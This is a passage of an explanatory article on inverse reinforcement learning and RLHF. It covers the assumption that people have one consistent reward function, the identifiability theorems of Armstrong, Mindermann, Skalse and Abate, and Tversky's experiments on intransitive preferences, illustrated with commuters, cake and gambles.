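# Inverse reinforcement learning and inconsistent human values

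## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a goal, written as a numerical reward, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of that reward as possible. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers have used it to train robots. It appeals to people who work on AI safety because a machine might learn what someone wants by watching them, so nobody would have to write human values down in full.

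Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person has one definite reward function, which stays the same from day to day and which their behaviour serves more or less well. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described human values as "changeable, manipulable, underdefined, and contradictory" in a 2019 research agenda, though he still hoped to build a single function out of them.

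### States, actions, policies and rewards

A commuter can reach her office by a direct train or by a route with one change, which is slightly faster if she makes the connection. Her state is her situation at a given moment, such as being on the home platform at eight o'clock, at the interchange or at her desk. An action is something she can do in that state, such as boarding the direct train. Her policy gives the action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action she might take. The reward function assigns a number to every step according to how good it is for her. It might subtract a point for each ten minutes of travel and add five for arriving on time. The rest depends on the world, most importantly the probability that one state follows another. For example, she might make the connection nine times in ten.

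The reward of a single step is a poor guide to action, because boarding a train matters mostly for what comes later. The theory therefore adds up rewards over time and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps ahead count for 8.1 now. The value of taking action a in state s is the total she can expect if she does so and then acts as well as possible ever after:

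Q(s, a) = expected [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the reward function, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available to her in that state.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in such a world. They gave three algorithms, two for a learner that knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic learner that has seen only some of the person's journeys. In every case, a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb that picks the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. Later proofs show that no amount of behaviour alone is enough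 to identify the true reward function.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the problem more generally. Someone has computed a policy from an unknown reward function, and the learner sees the policy and has to infer a reward function as similar as possible to the original. This version no longer requires the behaviour to be optimal, but it still assumes that the reward function existed first and produced the behaviour.

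### Why learn a reward at all

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. It would be simpler to copy her by recording what she does in each state and fitting a rule, or policy, to the record. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey, quotes two reasons Ng and Russell gave for inferring the reward instead. The scientific reason was that if reinforcement learning is a fair model of how humans and animals learn, then the reward is worth measuring. The practical reason was that a machine needs a reward function to learn by reinforcement, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one (scrambling an egg is one of the survey's examples). Ng and Russell also thought that a reward was often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. For example, "get there quickly, and sit down if you can"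 covers thousands of situations that a policy has to list one by one.

A learned reward can also remain useful when circumstances change. If the direct line closes, a copy of the commuter's habits is useless, but a machine that has learned what she wants from a journey can work out a new one. Rawat and Rust describe a simulation in which four-legged robots learned to walk from demonstrations. When the experimenters disabled two legs, a robot trained by imitation failed completely, but one with a separately learned reward developed a new crawling gait. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

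These successes are good evidence that IRL is useful, but weaker evidence that it finds what people value. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough if the aim is to imitate the expert, but Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred reward has to match the real one if the aim is to understand someone's preferences. Designing a machine to act on human values involves the second aim.

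The advantage over copying also depends on the premise that Armstrong's description puts in doubt. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, picking those that will reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The learner reaches an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. However, the method assumes that the expert has the same reward function in every environment. It allows for an expert who acts less than optimally, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall, but not for one who wants different things in different places. If the commuter moves to the country and starts to care about other things, the old reward will still transfer, but it will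 no longer describe what the commuter wants.

### Three models of how reward leads to behaviour

To infer a person's reward from their behaviour, a learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how reward leads to behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three such models. In the formulas below, π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s.

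Optimality, the model that Ng and Russell used, means that the person only ever takes actions of the highest value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max Q(s, a′)

This is hard to believe of people, who make mistakes and have limited information and limited time to think.

Boltzmann rationality means that better options are more likely, without being certain:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

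The sum is over all available actions, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices become closer to optimal. Ramachandran and Amir brought this model into IRL in 2007, with a method that infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

Maximum causal entropy means that the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random:

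maximise expected Σ γᵗ (Rₜ + α Hₜ)

Rₜ is the reward at step t, Hₜ is the entropy of her policy at that step (a measure of its randomness), and α is the weight of the bonus. Skalse and Abate defend the bonus as a way to account for one's own mistakes. A commuter who knows that she sometimes blunders may take the direct train even if a perfect traveller would change. The bonus is large where several actions are about equally good and close to zero where only one will do, so it raises the value of a forgiving route relative to an unforgiving one. The resulting choice probabilities have the same form as Boltzmann's, except that their values include future bonuses.

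Economists reached almost the same formula from a different starting point. In the models of choice that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, but some of her reasons (a headache, a heavy bag) are hidden from the analyst, so her choices look random. If the hidden part follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities are identical to those of maximum causal entropy. The same probabilities can therefore describe someone who likes to keep her options open or someone who always has a reason that nobody recorded, and in both cases the model assumes that she doesn't want incompatible things.

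### How a contradiction turns into noise

With only two options, A and B, and β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. IRL uses the formula in reverse, since the gap equals the logarithm of the odds:

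gap = ln( P(A) / P(B) )

If the commuter takes the direct train 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, about 2.2. (With β at 2 the same choices would give a gap of 1.1. Choices fix only the product of the two, so a strong preference carelessly pursued looks just like a mild one pursued with care.)

Now suppose that over four working weeks she takes the direct train on all twenty mornings and the connecting route on all twenty evenings. A learner that records only the route has forty choices, twenty of each kind. The odds are even and ln 1 is 0, so it infers a gap of zero, as if she were indifferent and chose by tossing a coin. But her choices were perfectly predictable from the time of day. The fitted model gives her sequence of choices a probability of about one in a trillion. No other gap would give it a higher probability, and the gap is the only thing the learner can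 adjust.

That misreading would leave her worse off. Suppose she prefers the direct train by three points in the morning and the other route by three points in the evening. An assistant that takes her to be indifferent will book whichever ticket is cheaper, and she will lose three points on half her journeys. The learned reward function counts no loss on those journeys, so there is no warning of the error.

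Adding the time of day to the state removes the contradiction, because the learner can then infer a strong preference in the morning and the opposite one in the evening. For trains this seems right, since she may want to work on the way in and look out of the window on the way home. But suppose her booking app lists the direct train first in the morning and the connecting route first in the evening, and she taps whatever is at the top. Adding the list order to the state fits her choices just as well, but it produces a reward function in which she cares strongly about the order of a list. Her choices are the same in both cases, so deciding whether she switches for a reason or by mistake requires a judgement about her that the choices alone can't supply.

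### The same formula in language models

Mainly specialists use IRL in the strict sense, but the Boltzmann assumption has spread much further through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to make chatbots helpful. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls RLHF the canonical approach for large language models and describes three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use these judgments to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its first-stage version.

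The second stage needs a rule that connects scores to verdicts, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ it reads

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

where r is the score. This is the commuter's formula with answers in place of trains. A score gap of 1 again means a 73% chance of preference, and a 90% rate of preference again means a gap of ln 9. Economists know it as the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the verdicts without a separate reward model, rests on the same equation.

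So the contradiction vanishes here in the same way. Suppose that an annotator prefers the blunt answer to a medical question when she is fresh and the gentle one when she is tired. Over many comparisons the two answers earn equal scores, and the language model learns that the difference between them does not matter. Such shifts are likely enough, given that preference labels are judgements made under time pressure and possible ambiguity, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. (When developers pool the verdicts of many annotators, disagreement between people goes into the same noise term. That is a separate problem with a literature of its own, and it would remain if every annotator were perfectly consistent.)

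Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model can reasonably reply that it doesn't claim human values are literally a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the model as deliberately minimal and recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complicated process. That is a fair account of the second stage, but it fits the third stage less well. There, developers optimise the language model against the score as if it were the goal, so whatever the approximation left out is also missing from the goal.

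### What a consistent reward function requires

Here, a reward function is consistent if it ranks every option, stays fixed over time and does not depend on how a question is worded. Value learning adds the condition that the learner cannot alter the function by learning it. These conditions break down into five requirements, which come mostly from the function's mathematical form. A function that assigns numbers to options inherits the properties of numbers, and anything that is not an input cannot affect the result.

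Completeness requires that, of any two options, one is better or the two are equally good. A reward function assigns each option a number, and any two numbers can be compared, so it cannot represent a question the person has left open. Values are *underdefined* where the person has no answer to give. Someone who must choose between a better job abroad and staying near her ageing parents may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. If pressed, she will pick something. If she picks each option half the time, the Boltzmann formula gives a reward difference of zero, which means that the two are equally good, even though she never said so.

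Transitivity requires that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. Values are *contradictory* when no single ranking fits all of a person's comparisons. A diner might choose fish over steak for her health, steak over pasta for the taste, and pasta over fish for the price. If she makes each of these choices 73% of the time, each implies a gap of about 1 between the two dishes' scores in the Bradley-Terry model. But the gaps from fish to steak to pasta and back to fish must add up to 0, so the model fits best when all three dishes have the same score, which treats her choices as random.

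The assumption that noise takes this form can be tested. Bradley-Terry and related models imply that if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, then A must beat C at least 80% of the time. (Bradley-Terry itself predicts 90%.) *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this test to choices made by language models and found significant violations in every model and every dataset, which no single ranking with independent noise could explain. This result doesn't establish anything about people, but it shows that data can count against the assumption if someone examines the pattern of the errors as well as the averages.

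Independence of framing requires the reward function to assign an option the same reward however it is described. The function takes only states and actions as inputs, so the wording of a question can't affect the result. When wording does change a person's judgment, their values are also contradictory, because they judge the same option differently. For example, a commuter might accept a train that runs on time nine days in ten but reject one that is late one day in ten.

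Stability over time means that the reward function does not depend on the date. Values are *changeable* if the same person ranks the same options differently at different times. The standard models exclude even a common case of this. They discount the future at a constant rate, so a person who prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days must also prefer £110 tomorrow to £100 today. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research in which people's choices better fit a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. For example, if a payment's value is divided by 1 + 0.2 × days of delay, £110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 and £100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, so the person plans to wait the extra day. After 30 days, the values are 91.7 and 100, so she takes the smaller sum. A learner given both the plan and the choice has to treat one of them as an error or average the two.

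Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's reward function is independent of the learner, meaning that it doesn't change when the learner watches, questions or helps them. Values that do change in this way are *manipulable*. Even in the work of Villin and colleagues, where the learner chooses which situations the expert will face, the expert's reward function stays the same throughout. But if a travel app suggests the scenic route to a commuter every evening for a year, she may come to love it. The record of her choices will then look the same as if she had always strongly preferred scenery.

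## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

Every afternoon a man walks from his office to a bakery, eats a slice of cake and goes home. Suppose a learner has watched him long enough to predict what he would do in any situation. Researchers have proved several results about how much the learner could then know about his reward function. The answer depends mostly on what it assumes about his rationality.

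### What stays hidden even if he is rational

If the man always acts optimally and the learner knows it, his behaviour still leaves a mild ambiguity about his rewards. It can't reveal their scale or their zero point, because doubling them all, or adding one point to every step, leaves the same behaviour optimal.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also leaves behaviour alone. It moves reward between earlier and later steps. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward function:

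R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the bakery and 0 everywhere else. Under R₂ the man gains 9 extra points for entering the bakery and loses 10 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 when he decides whether to go in, and the two changes cancel out.

Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour when an action's result depends on chance. Suppose the cake is fresh on half of all days. A man who gets 4 points from fresh cake and −2 from stale cake averages 1 point a visit, as does a man who gets −2 from fresh cake and 4 from stale, so both keep coming. Shifting reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average fixed is called S′-redistribution.

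Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If a person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner correctly assumes this, it can narrow the person's reward function down to a set of functions that all give this same ranking. The learner can infer less from a person who never makes mistakes, because that person's choices don't show how they rank the options they reject.

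Watching him in more environments removes part of the ambiguity. If the bakery starts to have fresh cake on eight days in ten, the man with ordinary tastes averages 2.8 points a visit and the man with odd tastes −0.8, so only one of them keeps coming. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a 2016 analysis by Amin and Singh in which optimal behaviour across all possible environments settles everything except the scale and the zero point, which make no difference to what anyone prefers. (If the reward can depend on the state he arrives in, as it does here, potential shaping survives too. The cancellation at the bakery door holds whatever the odds, so it does no harm until someone uses the learned reward with a different discount factor.)

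### Any reward fits any behaviour

The man may not be rational, however. Perhaps he would rather be slim but gives in every afternoon. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. They assume the learner has the best possible evidence, complete knowledge of the person's policy π and of the world he acts in. A pair is compatible with that evidence if p(R) = π.

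Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The man may love cake, hate it or care only about something unrelated, and in each case some planner has him eating cake at four o'clock. Observing him in more environments doesn't help, because π already specifies what he does in every situation.

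Answering a question is also an action, so π already includes everything he would say if the learner asked him what he wants. If he says he wishes he ate less cake, the learner still has to decide whether his words or his eating habits are the better guide to what he wants, which is a question about his planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also put it in terms of probability. To infer R from π, a learner needs the probability of π given R:

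P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so it has no value until someone supplies P(p), a view about which planners are likely.

The theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show that the man lacks a consistent reward function, since any behaviour, however contradictory, fits some consistent reward function combined with a suitable planner. Tests that do find violations, such as the one on language models' choices, reject only the combination of a reward function and a particular behavioural model.

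An assistant that knows nothing about the man's reward function might still hope to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted reward signal. The regret Reg(π, R) is the value that R assigns to the best policy minus the value it assigns to π. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

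so there is always some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as possible. For example, suppose that the assistant only decides whether to serve cake, and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst possible mistake costs 2 points, as when it serves cake to a man who gets −1 from cake and 1 from going without. Always serving and never serving both risk that loss. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average in the worst case, which is exactly half, and no other rule does better. The bound covers every reward function, including absurd ones, so an assistant with any grounds for thinking some of them unlikely can expect to do better on average.

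### Why simplicity does not help

Results of this kind are common in learning theory and usually cause few problems. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but scientists generally do well by preferring the simple ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Its most general formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A planner that turns a love of pigeons into a habit of eating cake looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out and leave something sensible.

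Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations survive. They constructed three pairs that fit any policy whatever, which they call degenerate:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The man wants nothing. His planner ignores rewards and produces his policy, so he eats cake as a knee jerks.
- **A greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else.** The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. He eats cake because eating cake is what he values at four o'clock, and if he trips on the kerb, he values tripping.
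- **An anti-greedy planner with a reward of −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else.** The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. He detests cake, along with everything else he has ever done, and he unfailingly chooses the worst.

These pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function yields the man's policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, such as a reward of zero or a loop that finds the largest number, so its length is close to that minimum.

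A second proof shows that even a sensible explanation has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. The man's friends might say that he enjoys cake, cares more about his health and gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. Reversing the sign of every reward, and replacing the planner p with −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, gives a different explanation. In this one, he dislikes cake, wants even more to become ill, and has a planner that works against him, but he behaves identically. An assistant that adopted the reversed explanation would try to damage his health. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't distinguish the reversed explanation from the friends' one.

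### What is only argued

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the friends' account is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would actively favour the absurd explanations. This is a conjecture they can't prove, because a "reasonable" pair means one that matches human judgements of rationality, and nobody has formally defined those judgements. Such a definition would largely solve the original problem.

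In support, Armstrong and Mindermann first point to how much detail any reasonable pair must contain. It has to fix how strong each bias is in every situation, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That alone isn't enough, because the detail might already be in the policy. Their more important argument is that people explain the same behaviour differently. In 1984 Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same acts. Slovic and Tversky reported in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. If one policy supports many reasonable accounts, picking one of them takes information that the policy does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers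 have looked for a simple rule for centuries without success, which they admit is only suggestive.

The conjecture is plausible, and even a modest difference in length would matter. In the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight, so a hypothesis twenty bits longer is about a million times less likely. But the main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the friends' account would then be roughly as simple as the degenerate pairs and its mirror image, and Occam's razor would still give no reason to choose it.

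### Possible ways out

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the friends' account and every rival account takes many pages. Switching between two languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their proofs to languages in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, are short. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question, which leaves a gap in the argument. The gap is hard to exploit, though, because designing a language that favours the friends' account requires already knowing that account.

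Another idea is to penalise explanations for being slow to compute as well as for being long. The indifferent pair is quick, since it runs the man's policy only once. The greedy pair is slower if its planner compares every possible action with what the man would do, running his whole policy each time. But it can be almost as quick as the indifferent pair if its planner can read the code of the reward function, find the policy inside it and run that directly. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows an explanation in which the man is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

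Evidence about a person's internal reasoning is more promising, because the theorems concern only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must call or fold against Bob, who can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the tens. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. If a computer program made her decisions, reading it would show which explanation was right, provided that the variable named after the cards really represented them.

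Brain data would probably rule out the crudest explanations, since a person's brain is unlikely to contain a rule for valuing whatever that person does. The man's cake is a harder case. A scan might show one process that drives him towards the cake and another that holds him back, but nobody has labelled the variables in a brain, so someone would still have to decide which process reflects what he values.

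Yet people regularly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. The theorems apply to them too, so they must share premises beyond simplicity that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises normative assumptions. They include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The man's friends might assume that hardly anyone wants to be ill, and that what he says calmly at breakfast counts for more than what he reaches for at four.

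Value learning therefore logically requires at least one normative assumption, however much behaviour is observed. The proofs do not show how strong the assumptions must be. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few weak ones, combined with plenty of data, would be enough, and Armstrong's 2019 agenda proposed starting from the comparisons people make in their own thoughts. Agreement between people does not show that their shared assumptions are correct, and the disagreements that support the conjecture show that people do not fully agree.

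### Which errors are harmless

The usual normative assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is the behavioural model, which fixes the planner in advance. Any such model will be somewhat wrong about a real person, and Skalse and Abate worked out which errors matter. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour if its mistaken model were correct. The mistake is harmless if the reward function the learner finds always has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, always ranks all policies in the same order.

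A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about the man in many ways and still meet the weaker standard. It gets the optimal policies right as long as he takes every available action at least occasionally and, in each state, takes the best action most often. His mistakes need not follow the exponential formula. If cake is best for him and he chooses it on 60% of days, it doesn't matter how he divides the other 40% among fruit, biscuits and nothing. Under the stricter standard, the learner can be wrong only about the value of β. Similarly, a learner that uses the maximum causal entropy model can be wrong only about the weight on the randomness bonus. A learner that assumes optimality fails even the weaker standard if that assumption is wrong in any way.

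Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of human choice, handles random slips well but fails when a bias is strong enough to determine someone's usual behaviour. Suppose a man would be better off with fruit but eats cake on most days. The learner treats his most frequent choice as his best one and concludes that he wants cake.

### How small errors become large ones

These results depend on an exact match between optimal policies or rankings. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a slightly wrong model would give only a slightly wrong reward function, using a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It sets upper and lower limits on how much of the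 value at stake someone could lose, in the worst case, by optimising one function when the other is correct.

They found that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that a small error in the observed policy leads to only a small error in the reward function. In a continuous model, such as Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour. Under Boltzmann rationality with β at 1, a man chooses cake over fruit 50.5% of the time if he values it 0.02 points more, and 49.5% of the time if he values it 0.02 points less. A mild bias or a short record could easily shift the observed rate by that one percentage point and reverse the inferred preference.

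Considering only reward functions above a certain size doesn't exclude people who hardly care whether they get cake or fruit. A reward function can be large because it contains a lot of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, and still contain only a tiny preference for one over the other.

A man who is almost indifferent loses little when an assistant gets his preference backwards, because the distance measures losses relative to what is at stake. But someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly can also split his choices almost evenly, and he could lose a lot.

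A wrong discount factor causes a different problem. Suppose that the man gets 5 points for entering the bakery and nothing for going straight home, and that his discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. Potential shaping with Φ at −1,000 in the bakery produces a new reward function that subtracts 900 points for entering and adds 1,000 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.90, the detour is worth 5 − 900 + 900 = 5, as before, so the learner can't distinguish the two functions and may choose either. At the man's real discount factor, the new function makes the detour worth 5 − 900 + 890 = −5. An assistant that used the new function to plan for him would keep him out of the bakery.

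The problem remains when the discount factors are closer, because larger shaping makes up for the smaller gap. With factors of 0.8999 and 0.90, a potential of −100,000 has the same effect. Skalse and Abate proved that, however small the gap, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, the distance between unrelated reward functions. The only exception is a world in which actions do not affect what happens next. The proof covers every model whose output is unchanged by potential shaping, including all three standard ones. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Someone who discounts hyperbolically has no constant discount factor for a learner to get right, though Skalse and Abate leave open whether an equivalent theorem holds for hyperbolic models.

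Being wrong about the dynamics, the chances that each action leads to each result, is just as damaging. The two men with opposite tastes in cake behave identically if the cake is fresh half the time. If a learner assumes those odds when the man is acting on an eight-in-ten chance of fresh cake, it can't determine which of the two reward functions to return, though at the real odds one favours the bakery and the other favours staying away. Again, a mistake of any size is enough, even about a single action in a single state. People's false beliefs make such mistakes likely. If a man wrongly thinks the cake is sugar-free, he acts on odds that differ from the true ones, and a learner that uses the true odds will misinterpret his behaviour.

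These are worst-case results, and a learner that favours small or simple reward functions would be unlikely to infer a reward of 1,000 points for leaving a bakery. The problem disappears in some restricted sets of reward functions. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one step in the whole environment carries any reward. But such a restriction is safe only if the person's true reward function meets it, and observing behaviour can't confirm that. The proofs therefore show that the standard models come with no guarantee. They don't show that the models usually fail, and simulations and user studies have identified conditions under which the errors stay small.

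### People who are still learning what they like

The results so far treat the man's policy as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone whose behaviour improves with experience. Suppose the man moves to a new town, tries the cakes at the local bakery one by one and settles on lemon. He learns how much he enjoys each cake by eating it, but an observer sees only what he orders.

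One way to model him is as a no-regret learner, whose average daily loss, compared with always ordering the best cake, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify his favourite by guessing each day that it is whatever he ordered the day before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's guesses lose at most 1 point more in total than his choices do, so the observer's average loss also shrinks towards zero. If his best choice depends on the situation, the observer can keep a separate guess for each situation, which adds at most 1 point per situation to the total loss.

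But the observer can't learn how much he likes anything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with the example of a man who orders lemon cake every day from the start. He has no regret if lemon is worth 1 and every other cake 0, and he has none if all the cakes are equally good. He behaves the same way in both cases, so any estimate is far from the truth in at least one of them, however long the observer watches. The observer therefore can't tell whether he would be happy with carrot cake if the lemon sold out.

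His choices reveal more in the second model, where his mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. He applies it to his current estimates of how good each cake is, and these estimates approach the truth over time. The observer counts how often he has ordered each cake and takes logarithms of the frequencies to get the rewards, as with the commuter's trains. If his own total error over T days grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster. The observer's average error then falls roughly as 1/√T, so a hundred times as much data gives about a tenth of the error.

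The guarantee is loose for cakes he rarely orders, and it applies only once he has tried every cake. The observer must also know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that the Boltzmann formula is a poor model of human limits, since someone would need perfect estimates of how good everything is to follow it exactly. They also leave open whether an observer could learn to reproduce his full pattern of choices with a similarly small total error.

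In both models his true reward function never changes, so the guarantees would not apply if eating lemon cake every day gave him a taste for it.

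## Choice experiments that test whether preferences are consistent

Behaviour alone can't rule out a consistent reward function, so a choice experiment needs an assumption about how people choose, usually that they mostly take what they prefer and sometimes make mistakes. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments for more than fifty years. They still argue about whether anyone really has circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but they have often reversed people's answers by changing the form, wording or timing of a question.

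### Gambles built to produce cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles that he expected to lead people to make cyclic choices. Each paid a prize or nothing. From gamble *a* to gamble *e*, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Players saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so a single step in probability was hard to see. Tversky thought some people would ignore that step and choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but would notice the larger difference between *a* and *e* and choose the better odds. Those choices violate transitivity because they form a cycle, with *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d*, *d* to *e*, and *e* to *a*.

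He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers suggested this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. The first participant chose *a* over *b* on 75% of trials, *b* over *c* on 85%, *c* over *d* on 80% and *d* over *e* on 85%, yet chose *a* over *e* on only 15%.

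Tversky tested the results for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated it, always in the direction he had predicted, and five of the six violations were significant by his statistical test.

A second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky first estimated how large a difference in intellect each student tended to overlook, then designed the applicants around that threshold. Among the 15 students he selected, 31% of triples of applicants formed a cycle, compared with the 20% he would expect from noisy but transitive choosers. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when Tversky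 explained the rule behind his choices, he thought it was reasonable.

Tversky believed that people also have intransitive preferences outside the laboratory. His example is a man who sets out to buy the basic version of a car for $2,089. Power steering, a radio and power brakes each in turn seem worth the small extra cost, but when the price reaches $2,593, he would rather have the basic car.

These experiments show that someone who knows how people simplify a choice can produce cycles in their preferences, and Tversky claimed no more than that. They provide little evidence of how common such cycles are, because he selected participants who showed the pattern and the effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. When he tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern on the original set, but only 6 did when the steps in probability were wider, and 8 did when the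 steps in the prize were narrower.

### Noise, changing preferences and contradiction

When a person's choices are added up, they can form a cycle even if the person never held contradictory preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an adviser whose student repeatedly asks her to choose between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 of 30 choices, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so she has a consistent ranking on any given day.

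Random slips around one ranking, a ranking that changes from one occasion to the next, and a real contradiction can all look alike in the data. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) say that the difficulty of telling true violations of transitivity from random errors has frustrated research on the subject. The percentages of times people choose each option help distinguish the three explanations, because each allows a different range of percentages.

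Suppose a man chooses soup over salad on 60% of days and salad over pie on 70%. If he has one ranking with independent noise, he must choose soup over pie at least 70% of the time. This follows from strong stochastic transitivity, the same rule that the language models' choices broke. Under this rule, someone who chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

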